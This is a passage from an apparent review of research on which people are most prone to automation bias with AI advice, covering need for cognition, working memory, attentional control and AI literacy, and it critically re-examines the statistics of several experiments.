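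Asking people to rate their confidence may change how they behave. In the experiment where Marcoccia and colleagues asked for ratings, people without AI declined to answer only 17% of the time, far less than in the two earlier experiments, and the researchers suspect that the question encouraged guessing. It is safer to collect the ratings in the separate session that supplies the unaided baseline. The tester can then compare a reviewer's confidence on the cases they got right with their confidence on the cases they got wrong. A reviewer who is equally confident in both cannot rely on that confidence to decide when to overrule the AI, even if they judge their overall ability accurately.

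## Need for cognition, cognitive reflection and intelligence

Confidence helps a reviewer only once they have noticed that something may be wrong, and noticing often takes thought. People who think harder or better might therefore be less prone to automation bias. Researchers have looked for this link using three easily confused measures: need for cognition, cognitive reflection and intelligence.

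Need for cognition is how much a person enjoys and seeks effortful thinking. Researchers measure it with a questionnaire. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used a version in which people rate how well statements such as "Thinking is not my idea of fun" describe them.

Cognitive reflection is the tendency to check and override a tempting wrong first answer. Tests of it consist of short puzzles. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong et al., 2026) used one in which a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, and participants had to say on which day it reaches half of its day-10 size. Day 5 comes to mind first, but the answer is day 9.

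Intelligence in this research usually means fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning. A typical question asks for the next number in the series 2, 3, 5, 8, 12. (It is 17, because the gaps grow by one each time.)

Need for cognition, cognitive reflection and intelligence tend to go together, but not always. Someone can love chess but play it badly, and a very able accountant may avoid any thinking that the job doesn't require.

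Need for cognition, cognitive reflection and intelligence could all protect people from automation bias by helping them check the AI's answer. People can work out their own answer first and compare the two, or read the AI's explanation closely and perhaps find a step that doesn't follow. Need for cognition should affect whether people make this effort, and intelligence should affect whether it leads them to the right answer. Cognitive reflection should matter most when the AI's wrong answer feels right. But the effort can also mislead people, because studying a fluent argument for a wrong answer may persuade them that it is correct.

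### Interfaces that force people to think

If people accept wrong advice because they don't think about it, an interface that makes them think should help. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 online workers. For each pictured meal, participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested swaps and gave figures to justify them. In a quarter of cases, it suggested replacing an ingredient that wasn't the main source of carbohydrates.

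Some participants saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others faced a "cognitive forcing function", meaning they had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw it. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately picked the right ingredient to remove in 8% of cases, and people who faced a forcing function did so in 27%. People with no AI did so in 49%, so the forcing functions undid a little under half of the harm from wrong suggestions.

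Buçinca and colleagues also gave participants a four-item need for cognition questionnaire and split them at the median score. They concluded that the obstacles mostly helped the high scorers. These are the results for cases where the AI was wrong:

| | High scorers, immediate advice | High scorers, obstacle | Low scorers, immediate advice | Low scorers, obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient and chose the best replacement | 2% | 11% | 3% | 7% |
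| Removed the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Removed the ingredient the AI suggested | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Removed some other wrong ingredient | 16% | 15% | 38% | 39% |

The conclusion depends mainly on the top row, where the improvement was statistically significant for high scorers but not for low scorers. That doesn't show that the two groups improved by different amounts, which would take a direct comparison. In the second row, both groups improved significantly and by similar amounts.

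The results in the third row don't fit well with the idea that liking to think protects people. High scorers followed the AI's wrong suggestion more often than low scorers did, with or without an obstacle. The difference is large, but the researchers did not test it. Low scorers may have followed the AI less often because they made many more mistakes of their own (fourth row), and someone who picks a different wrong ingredient can't also be following the AI. With an obstacle, high scorers who rejected the AI's ingredient were right about two times in three, compared with two in five for low scorers.

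A test that counted only accepted errors would therefore make the low scorers look safer, though they were no more likely to be right. High scorers were better at the task, finding the main source of carbohydrates in 67% of all cases, compared with 44% for low scorers. High scorers also preferred the immediate advice to the obstacles, while low scorers had no clear preference.

### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

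The most detailed evidence on how thinking style relates to following wrong AI answers comes from three experiments in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026). Participants solved seven puzzles like the sourdough one, and most had a chatbot they could consult or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. Shaw and Nave define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, but they measured whether people followed wrong answers, which someone might also do after careful thought.

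Study 1 took place in a laboratory with 359 people, 121 of whom had no chatbot. The others consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. People with the chatbot also had higher average confidence (77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those without it), although about half of the answers it was set to give were wrong.

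The 79.8% rate of accepting wrong advice includes people who would have made the same mistake alone. There were probably many of them, since people without the chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong and the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that come to mind first. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of the harm the chatbot did.

After the puzzles, participants filled in short questionnaires on trust in AI and need for cognition, then took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence. The table shows how the odds of each outcome changed for someone who scored one standard deviation higher. The Study 2 figures are converted from the published coefficients.

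| | Consulting the chatbot (Study 1) | Solving the puzzle when the chatbot was set to be wrong (Study 1) | Following a wrong answer after consulting (Study 1) | Following the chatbot after consulting (Study 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 1.64 | 0.36 | 3.47 | 2.51 |
| Need for cognition | 0.65 | 1.86 | 0.74 (not significant) | 0.84 (not significant) |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.70 (not significant) | 1.96 | 0.23 | 1.09 (not significant) |

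If an average participant follows 80% of wrong answers (odds of 4 to 1), an odds ratio of 0.23 would lower that to about 48%, and one of 3.47 would raise it to about 93%. The ratio of 0.74 for need for cognition would lower it only to about 75%, and with a p-value of 0.41, that difference could easily be chance. But the plausible range for this ratio, 0.36 to 1.51, is wide enough that Study 1 doesn't rule out a useful amount of protection.

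In Study 1, people who enjoy thinking solved more puzzles when the chatbot was set to be wrong, but they were not reliably better at rejecting its wrong answers once they had consulted it. Both results can hold because participants did not consult the chatbot on 47% of the puzzles where it was set to be wrong, so they saw no wrong advice on those puzzles. People who enjoy thinking consulted it less and therefore saw fewer of its wrong answers. They may also have been better at the puzzles.

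(Study 1 also measured need for closure, the wish to have a definite answer and be done with a question. It did not predict accuracy or use of the chatbot, but people who scored higher were somewhat more likely to follow its answers.)

Study 2 had 485 participants, some in the laboratory and some online, and about half had 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit made people worse at the puzzles but hardly changed how often they followed the chatbot's wrong answers (72.3%, against 74.6% without the limit). Trust in AI again predicted how often people followed the chatbot, and need for cognition again did not. Fluid intelligence, which had been the best protection in Study 1, had no visible effect.

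This apparent failure to replicate may arise because the two analyses measure different things. The Study 1 figure for fluid intelligence covers only wrong answers, while the Study 2 figure appears to cover all the answers people asked for, right and wrong. More intelligent participants should follow more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, and these effects would cancel out in a combined figure.

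In Study 2, Shaw and Nave also compared participants who used the chatbot at least twice with those who used it once or never. The frequent users scored slightly lower on need for cognition (3.36 against 3.57). The difference was highly significant, but the test seems to count each puzzle as a separate person, since it has over 2,400 degrees of freedom for 485 participants. This would make the difference look more certain than it is. In another analysis of the same experiment, need for cognition was not significantly linked to chatbot use (p = 0.10).

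Study 3 tested whether motivation and feedback would help, using 450 online participants. Some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and were told after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for participants without payment or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. The same people received both payment and feedback, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Even with both, when participants asked for an answer and got a wrong one, they usually followed it.

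### The pooled analysis and the short version

Shaw and Nave then combined the three studies with a small online sample, for a total of 1,372 people. The odds of solving a puzzle were about 16 times higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong. That ratio would fall to about 13 for someone one standard deviation above average in need for cognition, and to about 11 for someone equally far above average in fluid intelligence. It would rise to about 45 for someone equally high in trust. By this measure, need for cognition offers a little protection (odds ratio 0.83, p = 0.032).

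Need for cognition looks much more important in another pooled analysis, which covers only puzzles where people consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer. People followed that answer 73.2% of the time, rejected it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time. People with a higher need for cognition had roughly half the odds of following the chatbot rather than rejecting its answer and solving the puzzle (odds ratio 0.46). The odds ratio was 0.37 for fluid intelligence and 4.36 for trust.

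The paper's abstract gives a simpler account, in which surrender was greater among people who trusted AI more, enjoyed thinking less or did worse on the intelligence test. *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), a Wharton Executive Education article for managers, goes further and describes analytical people as "better protected" and more likely to push back on a faulty answer. The pooled results support the abstract. But in both studies that reported the figure separately, need for cognition did not reliably predict whether people followed the chatbot after consulting it. The strong pooled result also counts a rejection as a success only if the person solved the puzzle.

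### Resisting advice or being good at puzzles

Counting only successful rejections mixes two abilities: solving the puzzle and resisting bad advice. Suppose two people are equally easy to sway, and each gives up a right answer half of the time when the chatbot contradicts it. One can solve 80% of the puzzles alone, and the other 40%. If the chatbot is always wrong and never corrects a mistake, the stronger solver ends up with 40% right and the weaker one with 20%. The odds ratio is about 2.7 in favour of the stronger solver, even though the two are equally good at resisting advice.

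The choice of puzzles makes this problem worse. They come from a test of cognitive reflection, so people's performance on them measures one of the traits being studied. Because Shaw and Nave didn't measure cognitive reflection separately, their experiments can't show whether it protects people on other kinds of task. A better design would measure cognitive reflection beforehand with different puzzles and compare people's relative self-reliance.

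The mixture matters to an employer mainly when the work differs from the test, because skill at trick questions about sourdough may not help a reviewer check drug doses.

Participants rated their trust in AI after the puzzles, which is a problem for the results on trust, although these otherwise look like the most consistent in the paper. In the first two studies nobody told participants which answers had been wrong, so someone who had taken five answers from the chatbot may have concluded that it was helpful. Following the advice could therefore be partly what made them trust AI.

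The link with fluid intelligence is harder to explain away like this, because following a chatbot is unlikely to make someone fail a number series a few minutes later. But some of the link may reflect effort on the day, since a participant who wanted to finish quickly might do badly on a two-minute test and also copy the chatbot's answers.

### Arguing with a chatbot

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, everyone had to talk to an adviser, which avoids the problem of people choosing whether to consult the AI. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of them, for up to five minutes each, with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct. After each conversation, they answered the question again. In the last of the four experiments, some participants had a human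 adviser instead.

The chatbot was very persuasive. In the third experiment, the last conversation always challenged a correct answer that the participant felt sure of. The chatbot still changed participants' minds in 21% of cases when it had argued for the wrong answer in all four earlier conversations and they had learned this each time. Without that feedback, the figure was 48%. It was 38% for participants who also got no feedback but whose chatbot had been right in all the earlier conversations.

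The first three experiments included a three-item measure of need for cognition, as part of a longer questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion. Jones and colleagues report that people who scored high on need for cognition "were best able to resist persuasion", but the effect is small. For each additional standard deviation of need for cognition, the chatbot's success rate was 3.9 percentage points lower. Someone one standard deviation above average would therefore change their mind about 8 percentage points less often than someone one standard deviation below.

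The questionnaire had ten parts, and testing all ten makes a chance finding more likely. After correction for this, the result for changed answers was just short of significance (p = 0.054), but a similar result for changes in confidence remained significant (p = 0.009).

The 3.9 points describe resistance to the chatbot's arguments in general, because the analysis adjusted for whether the chatbot was arguing for the truth. They don't show that people who like thinking were better at telling good arguments from bad, and some of them may just have been harder to persuade. The wording of the questionnaire could also have produced part of the effect. All three statements, such as "Learning new ways to think doesn't excite me very much," describe a dislike of thinking. Someone who tends to agree with any statement would therefore get a low score, and might agree with a chatbot for the same reason.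 Participants also filled in this questionnaire after the conversations.

Still, the result is useful alongside the puzzle experiments, because participants who said they had studied physics, logic or probability got more questions on those subjects right on their own but were no harder to persuade. If need for cognition had worked only by making people better at the task, this knowledge should have protected them too. Jones and colleagues suggest that willingness to think through an argument may help more than knowing the field. That is plausible for a five-minute debate with a fluent opponent, but the participants were mostly undergraduates rating their own knowledge, and few claimed to be advanced.

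### Consulting an AI and accepting its answer

Yu and colleagues tested whether people who like to think are less likely to use a chatbot. In their study, 498 American adults each did four short tasks with an optional chatbot. The tasks included adding 27 and 56, naming an Olympic medallist and writing a one-sentence review of a water bottle. Participants used the chatbot for 47% of the tasks.

In an experiment with an optional chatbot, need for cognition did not detectably predict who used it (p = 0.50). In a separate sample, however, people with a lower need for cognition expected help to save them more time. A four-item questionnaire on attitudes to AI, with statements such as "I believe that AI will improve my life," did predict chatbot use (p < 0.001).

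In Study 1 by Shaw and Nave, by contrast, people high in need for cognition consulted the chatbot less. The tasks may explain the difference. Someone who enjoys thinking has a reason to solve a good puzzle themselves, but may be as happy as anyone to hand over a product review to AI. If so, need for cognition would predict use of AI only for work that people find interesting.

Whether people used the chatbot is a poor guide to whether they accepted its output. Yu and colleagues counted anyone who typed at least one prompt as a user. One participant asked, "Is Simone Biles an Olympic medalist?", and so already had an answer in mind to check. Others wrote their own summary of a story and asked the chatbot for comments. All of them count as users, as does someone who pasted in the question and copied out the reply.

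The share of an AI's mistakes that end up in a person's work depends on both steps:

share of AI errors adopted = share of cases where the person consults the AI × share of its wrong answers they then accept

In Study 1 by Shaw and Nave, participants consulted the chatbot on 52.8% of cases and accepted 79.8% of its wrong answers, so they adopted about 42% of its errors. Someone who consults a chatbot on 30% of cases and accepts 80% of its wrong answers adopts 24% of its errors, and so does someone who consults it on 80% and accepts 30%. In an experiment with an optional chatbot, these two people would look equally careful despite their very different habits.

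Someone who rarely consults a chatbot but accepts 80% of its errors when they do would be a worse reviewer of AI output than a frequent user who accepts 30%, if both kept those rates. A reviewer sees the AI's answer in every case, so a habit of not asking offers no protection. The gap might be smaller in practice, because people who seldom ask may do so only when they are stuck, and could be more critical of answers they didn't need. Still, a reviewer's record of avoiding AI is a poor guide to how they will handle its mistakes, and so is any trait that mainly predicts who consults it.

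## Working memory and attentional control

Working memory capacity, the amount of information a person can hold and use at once, is limited even in reviewers who enjoy thinking. Attentional control is the ability to keep attention on a goal despite distraction.

Checking an automated aid's advice often depends on working memory. A reviewer comparing an AI summary with a patient's letter may have to remember the patient's weight from page one while finding the dose on page three and working out whether the dose suits the weight. A reviewer who loses track halfway may accept the summary without finishing the check.

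Attentional control should matter more for monitoring. If complacency is a problem of divided attention, as Parasuraman and Manzey argue, people who are easily distracted should be more prone to it. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, report that both complacency and automation bias tend to increase under high workload. Busy people may even rely on a poor system that they say they don't trust.

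### How the tests work

Researchers often measure working memory capacity with a complex span task. In one version, a person alternates between solving a simple sum and seeing a letter to remember. The sums stop people from rehearsing the letters. After two to nine rounds, the person recalls the letters in order and usually gets a point for each one in the right position. For example, someone who saw F, K, P and answers F, P, K scores one.

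A common test of attentional control is the antisaccade task, which Burgoyne and Engle (2020) call simple but "devilishly difficult". An asterisk flickers on one side of the screen, and the person has to look at the other side. The task requires almost no memory, but people's eyes automatically jump to moving things. Many studies of automation instead use a questionnaire on which people rate their own ability to focus and shift attention. These ratings can be inaccurate, since a distractible person may not notice how often their mind wanders.

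Working memory capacity and attentional control overlap, and some psychologists think that attentional control is more important. Draheim, Pak and colleagues (2022), in *The role of attention control in complex real-world tasks*, describe a study of 396 people in which working memory capacity and fluid intelligence were strongly related, but not to a statistically significant degree once the analysis accounted for attentional control. Pak, McLaughlin and Engle (2023), in *The Relevance of Attention Control, Not Working Memory, in Human Factors*, recommend measuring attentional control in studies of people and machines, and describe tests that take three minutes each. Lee and Engle (2026), in *Beyond Working Memory Capacity*, are more cautious, noting that the overlap varies between kinds of task. Randall Engle co-wrote all three papers, so tests of the idea by other groups would be valuable.

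### Better in general, or better when the aid is wrong

One operator might get 90% of cases right when an automated aid is right and 80% when it is wrong, while another gets 80% and 70%. The first may well have better working memory, but wrong advice lowers both operators' accuracy by ten percentage points. If the second operator's accuracy fell to 50% when the aid was wrong, working memory capacity might also help explain who resists wrong advice. Only this kind of difference in how much accuracy drops would be evidence about automation bias, and many studies don't test for it.

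Rovira, Pak and McLaughlin compared different degrees of automation in *Effects of individual differences in working memory on performance and trust* (2016). An aid with a low degree of automation might only organise the information, while one with a high degree recommends what to do. A higher degree helped people when the automation was right but made them do worse when it was wrong, especially if they had lower working memory. Working memory capacity therefore predicted how people responded to automation failure in particular.

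People with lower working memory capacity also trusted the aid more. They may have followed wrong advice because they couldn't keep the evidence in mind, or because they trusted the aid too much to look at the evidence. Their trust in the aid could also have been reasonable if they were worse at the task without it.

Ewart de Visser and colleagues at George Mason University had two-person teams defend against a simulated air attack using an imperfect automated aid. The experiment used two levels of workload and three levels of aid accuracy. According to the university's Human-Automation Interaction Lab, working memory capacity strongly predicted team performance, and the best predictor was the two members' average spatial working memory score. This result concerns general performance rather than automation bias specifically, and a team average can't show which member would have caught the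 aid's mistakes.

Brady, Shermadou and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction*, combined the available studies for the US Air Force. They found these average correlations:

| | Performance with automation | Monitoring tests | Multitasking tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | .43 | .31 | .27 |
| Attentional control (self-rated) | .33 | .28 | .16 |

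A correlation of .43 explains about 18% of the variance, more than most of the questionnaires on complacency and trust explained. But general mental ability correlates about as strongly with performance in jobs of all kinds, at .40 or above according to Brady and colleagues. So people with good working memory may do well with automation for the same reasons they do well without it. Brady and colleagues also wanted to estimate how personal traits relate to complacency, but there were too few comparable studies.

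### Noticing that something has failed

In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people supervised three automated displays at once, which were right 70%, 85% and 95% of the time. Participants overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and they caught fewer failures when they were busier.

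A display's accuracy made little difference to how well people detected its failures. Eye tracking showed that they looked at all three displays about equally, although the worst failed six times as often as the best. They seem to have trusted or distrusted the system as a whole.

These results show how the situation affects the detection of failures, but not which people detect them best. *Paying Attention to Trust* credits work by Foroughi's group from the same year with an early link between attentional control and performance with automation, though this is again a link with performance in general. The paper also describes earlier findings on working memory as mixed.

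In *Reaction Times to Consecutive Automation Failures*, Meike Jipp studied cognitive lock-up, in which an operator concentrates so long on one failure that they respond late to the next. According to EHS Today's *Multi-Tasking and Working Memory*, 85 students monitored a simulated flight display and an engine warning display, and those with weaker working memory and sustained attention were more prone to lock-up. Capacity did predict the response to failure here, but only after an earlier failure had alerted the students, and a reviewer checking an AI summary with one wrong dose gets no such warning.

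### The gene study

If working memory protects people from automation bias and is partly inherited, some genes might be linked to that bias. In *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012) tested one candidate, the dopamine beta-hydroxylase gene, which affects the balance between dopamine and norepinephrine, two brain chemicals involved in working memory. They tested 795 people for two variants of the gene and chose 100 young adults, 50 with the combination linked to low activity of the enzyme it encodes and 50 with the combination linked to high activity.

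Participants had ten seconds to pick the most dangerous enemy unit on a map and the right friendly unit to fight it. They did this first without help and later with an aid that gave wrong advice on 40 of 200 trials. They could press a button to see the distances between the units the aid had picked.

| Correct decisions | Low enzyme activity | High enzyme activity |
|---|---|---|
| Without the aid | 83.9% | 82.5% |
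| With right advice | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| With wrong advice | 86.5% | 75.4% |

The groups differed clearly only when the advice was wrong, which is the pattern a study of automation bias should look for. The low-activity group did slightly better with wrong advice than with no aid, perhaps because everyone had less practice during the unaided trials.

Both groups seldom pressed the button when the aid was right, but when it was wrong, the low-activity group pressed it more than twice as often as the other group. Since nobody knew in advance which recommendations were wrong, the low-activity group had probably seen something on the map that didn't fit. They seem to have been better at spotting a conflict, not just more inclined to check everything.

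Parasuraman and colleagues suspect that working memory explains the result, but they had no working memory scores for these participants. They also asked for a replication in a larger sample, but nobody appears to have published one in the fourteen years since.

The size of the effect is a reason for doubt. Between these two groups, genotype explained 12% of the variance in accuracy with wrong advice and 48% of the variance in how often people checked it. A single common gene variant usually explains well under 1% of the variance in a complex behaviour. Comparing only the extremes makes an effect look larger than it is in the whole population, but probably not by enough to explain this difference.

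Single-gene findings from small samples have a poor record, partly because small studies can detect small effects only by overestimating them. With 50 people per group, an observed difference has to reach about 0.4 standard deviations to be statistically significant, even if the true difference is much smaller.

Most candidate genes also have no meaningful effect on the behaviour they are studied for. Suppose researchers test 100 links between genes and behaviour, of which five are real. If a small study has a 20% chance of detecting each real link and a 5% chance of a false positive for each of the others, they will find, on average, one real link and nearly five false ones.

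Parasuraman and colleagues themselves note that reported links between another gene, COMT, and working memory proved weak and inconsistent when other researchers pooled the studies. *Dissociable Catecholaminergic Modulation of Visual Attention* likewise found no sign of the link that an earlier study had reported between COMT and sustained attention, but it tested healthy men, whereas the earlier study tested children, many of whom had a psychiatric diagnosis.

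### Staying alert

A reviewer also has to stay attentive when nothing has gone wrong for an hour. People generally get worse at detecting rare events as a watch goes on, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, recounts the argument that automation makes this problem more likely because it moves people from controlling a system to watching it. In one drone simulation, operators became worse at detecting threat warnings within about half an hour.

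Some people monitor better than others, but it is hard to predict who they will be. In the analysis by Brady and colleagues, working memory explained only about 10% of the variance in monitoring performance, while fluid intelligence explained 16%. Questionnaires on how people cope with a stressful task predicted performance about as well as working memory. People who said they concentrated on the task tended to monitor better (*r* = .34), and those who said they tried to avoid thinking about it tended to monitor worse (*r* = −.33). But how someone copes may depend on the task and the day, so it is not obviously a stable trait.

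*The Sustained Attention Paradox* argues that nobody can sustain perfect attention, and that employers should look for the best division of work between people and machines. Machines are better at routine monitoring, while people are better at judgments that depend on context. This advice is hard to apply to AI review, where organisations often give the routine monitoring to a person.

### Taking over from a self-driving car

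Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025), in *Highly automated driving*, tested 113 drivers in a simulator. Each driver read a text on a side screen for about six minutes while the car drove itself. The vehicle ahead then changed lanes, revealing a stationary car, and an alert signaled the driver to take over. The driver had eight seconds to avoid it, with two faster cars coming up in the next lane. Sixty-three drivers avoided a collision and 50 did not.

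The study included 15 measures of each driver's abilities and experience. Drivers who avoided a collision had better spatial working memory on average, but the difference would not have been significant after correction for the number of tests. A statistical model based on five of the measures, of which working memory was the most important, classified 71% of drivers correctly.

That figure is less impressive than it looks. Predicting that every driver would succeed would have been right 56% of the time, and a model with all 15 measures was right only 60% of the time. The researchers found the better, five-measure model by comparing more than 32,000 combinations of measures on the same drivers. They checked it by shuffling those five measures but did not repeat the search, so the model would probably do worse with new drivers.

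Drivers who were better at ignoring distractions were more likely to crash. Schnebelen and colleagues suspect that these drivers had concentrated so well on the reading that they were slow to switch their attention back to the road. If so, attentional control helps people pursue whatever goal they have, which may not be catching errors. For example, a reviewer with a quota of 50 cases an hour might use it to meet the quota.

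The experiment also measured how well people recover once they know they must act. An alert prompted the drivers to take over, so they did not have to detect a failure without warning.

### When capacity can help

Comparable tests with chatbots are hard to find, even in work from 2025 and 2026. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that users may accept a model's output without checking it when a task demands more than they can process. This idea is plausible but theoretical, and it implies that people with less capacity should reach that point sooner.

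Experiments with other kinds of automation suggest that working memory capacity should help most when people are busy, have the raw evidence in front of them and must combine several pieces of it quickly. The map task was like this, and a reviewer who has to compare a summary with a long letter on another screen is in a similar position. Putting the relevant sentence next to each claim in the summary would leave the reviewer less to remember, so working memory should matter less.

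Working memory capacity can't help people who never look at the evidence. Tests of working memory usually tell people to remember as much as they can, but as *Regulating Memory Use* points out, most everyday activities let people decide how much to keep in mind. People may see little reason to make the effort when a chatbot gives them an answer. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes a study in which several participants considered a chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable".

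Suppose better working memory raises the share of errors reviewers recognise in the letters they open from 60% to 80%. A reviewer who opens 90% of the letters would then recognise 72% of all errors instead of 54%, while one who opens only 10% would recognise 8% instead of 6%.

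## AI literacy and familiarity with AI

Someone who knows how AI systems fail has a reason to check their output. For example, a reviewer who has read that chatbots invent references may look up every reference in an AI-written report. This is the main argument that AI literacy, meaning knowledge of how AI systems work and fail, protects against automation bias. But people often learn about AI by using it, and when most of that use goes well, they also learn to stop checking.

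### Self-ratings, tests, use and training

Studies of "AI literacy" measure at least four different things:

- self-rated literacy, meaning how much people say they know about AI;
- tested knowledge, meaning how many factual questions about AI they answer correctly;
- frequency of use, which some researchers call familiarity or experience;
- training, meaning whether they have taken a course.

How often people use AI, how expert they feel and how much they know about it can differ. For example, a salesperson who uses a chatbot all day may feel like an expert but fail a short quiz on how it works, while a statistician who hardly ever uses one may pass.

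Using a system can build trust in it, even among people who know its limits. In their report on AI safety and automation bias, Kahn and colleagues quote Jon McNeill, Tesla's president in 2016, who wrote after testing the company's Autopilot, "I got so comfortable under Autopilot that I ended up blowing by exits". McNeill had been absorbed in emails and calls, which he added was not a recommended use. The report also cites a study in which drivers who started with a more capable automated system carried their trust over to other systems that might be less capable.

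According to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), chatbots' instant, fluent answers remove the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people to check their work, especially for novices.

Frequent users may also misread their own experience. Lu and Yin found in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* that people judge a model partly by how often it agrees with them on cases they feel sure about. If a user and a model share a misconception, the user will take each shared mistake as further evidence that the model works.

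### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) report the largest test of whether people's background in AI predicts their automation bias. They expected people who know nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who know a little to rely on it too much, and people who know a lot to rely on it about the right amount.

About 9,000 adults took part, roughly 1,000 each from Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the US. In Russia and China, the sample covered only city dwellers. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten harder rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In most of these rounds, they then received a recommendation and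 could change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI or a human analyst, and it was right or wrong at random. The researchers described the source as either extensively tested or still in testing.

Horowitz and Kahn measured familiarity (whether respondents had heard or read about AI), knowledge (two quiz questions) and experience (whether respondents had programmed or had used applications they recognised as AI). They combined these into an index of AI background from 0 to 1. They gave the quiz only a fifth of the weight because it was so hard that just 25 of the 9,016 respondents got both questions right.

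This table shows how often people changed their answer after advice from an AI, as estimated from curves that Horowitz and Kahn fitted to the data:

| | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Overall AI background | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The rise and fall match the prediction, but the percentages count every change of answer, whether the AI was right or wrong, so they are not rates of automation bias. They also include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person and there was nothing to change. People in the middle probably accepted more wrong advice than the others, but they may have accepted more right advice too.

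An additional analysis addresses the question more directly by counting only changes that turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, about half of these changes were improvements at the lowest level of AI background, compared with nearly 70% at the highest. This suggests that people who knew more about AI were better at telling when to follow it, though few participants scored near the top of the AI background index.

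The top end of the curve is uncertain for the same reason. The 16% for overall background seems to be for a perfect score of 1, but nobody scored above 0.86. At 0.86, the published coefficients give about 19%, almost the same as at the bottom end. They also give a peak at about 0.42, and three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so on that analysis the people most easily swayed knew more about AI than most. In the raw averages, however, the peak is near the middle of the sample, so it is unclear which level of AI knowledge carries the most risk.

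The effect of AI background is also fairly small. Skill at recognising aircraft made at least as much difference, since people who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for people who got none right.

Horowitz and Kahn adjusted for country but did not report a separate curve for each of the nine countries, so the pattern may be stronger in some than in others, or absent in some.

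### The West Point comparison

If knowledge of AI protects people, a group that knows much more about AI should make fewer errors. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, where AI is part of the teaching. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets averaged 0.41 on the index of AI background, compared with 0.25 for the other group, and 14% of the cadets got both quiz questions right.

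In the easier rounds, where people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of rounds and the comparison group in 9.0%. These figures understate how often people switched when the AI was wrong, because the total seems to include rounds in which it was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, the adjusted estimates are 8% for cadets and 18% for the comparison group.

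The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45% of rounds. This is very unlikely to be right as stated, because only about half of the rounds had correct advice, and people would have had to reject about nine in ten pieces of it. The count appears to include people whose first answer was already correct and who therefore had nothing to change, so it can't be used to tell whether cadets made as much use of good advice as other people did. Cadets changed their answers less often in general (14% of the time, compared with 23% for the others), so some of their resistance to wrong advice may be a reluctance to change their minds.

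The comparison also does not show that AI education caused the gap in errors. Cadets were far better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice against the comparison group's 52%, where guessing would give 50%. The gap in errors remained after the researchers adjusted for this. But the cadets were also all at an American military academy, mostly men, and surveyed in 2025, while the comparison group took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

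AI background did not predict errors once the analysis controlled for group. The analysis tested only for a linear relationship, so it could have missed a rise and fall like the one in the larger survey. Still, if AI knowledge were what protected the cadets, more knowledgeable people within each group should have tended to make fewer errors.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the aid had been through extensive testing, while the description made almost no difference to the comparison group. The cadets' average trust in AI was about the same as the comparison group's, but they were less inclined to believe that AI is more accurate than people.

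### Knowing less and wanting to use AI more

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports that people who know less about AI tend to be more receptive to using it. Many people assume the opposite. All 36 executives surveyed at an insurance company, for example, said they would target AI products at the more AI-literate customers.

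In one study, 234 students took a 25-question test on AI and then said how they would use a free chatbot for four writing assignments. Each extra correct answer was associated with an average drop of 0.05 points on a five-point scale of willingness, or half a point for ten more correct answers. The published statistics convert to a correlation of about −.23. Those from three further studies convert to correlations between −.07 and −.32.

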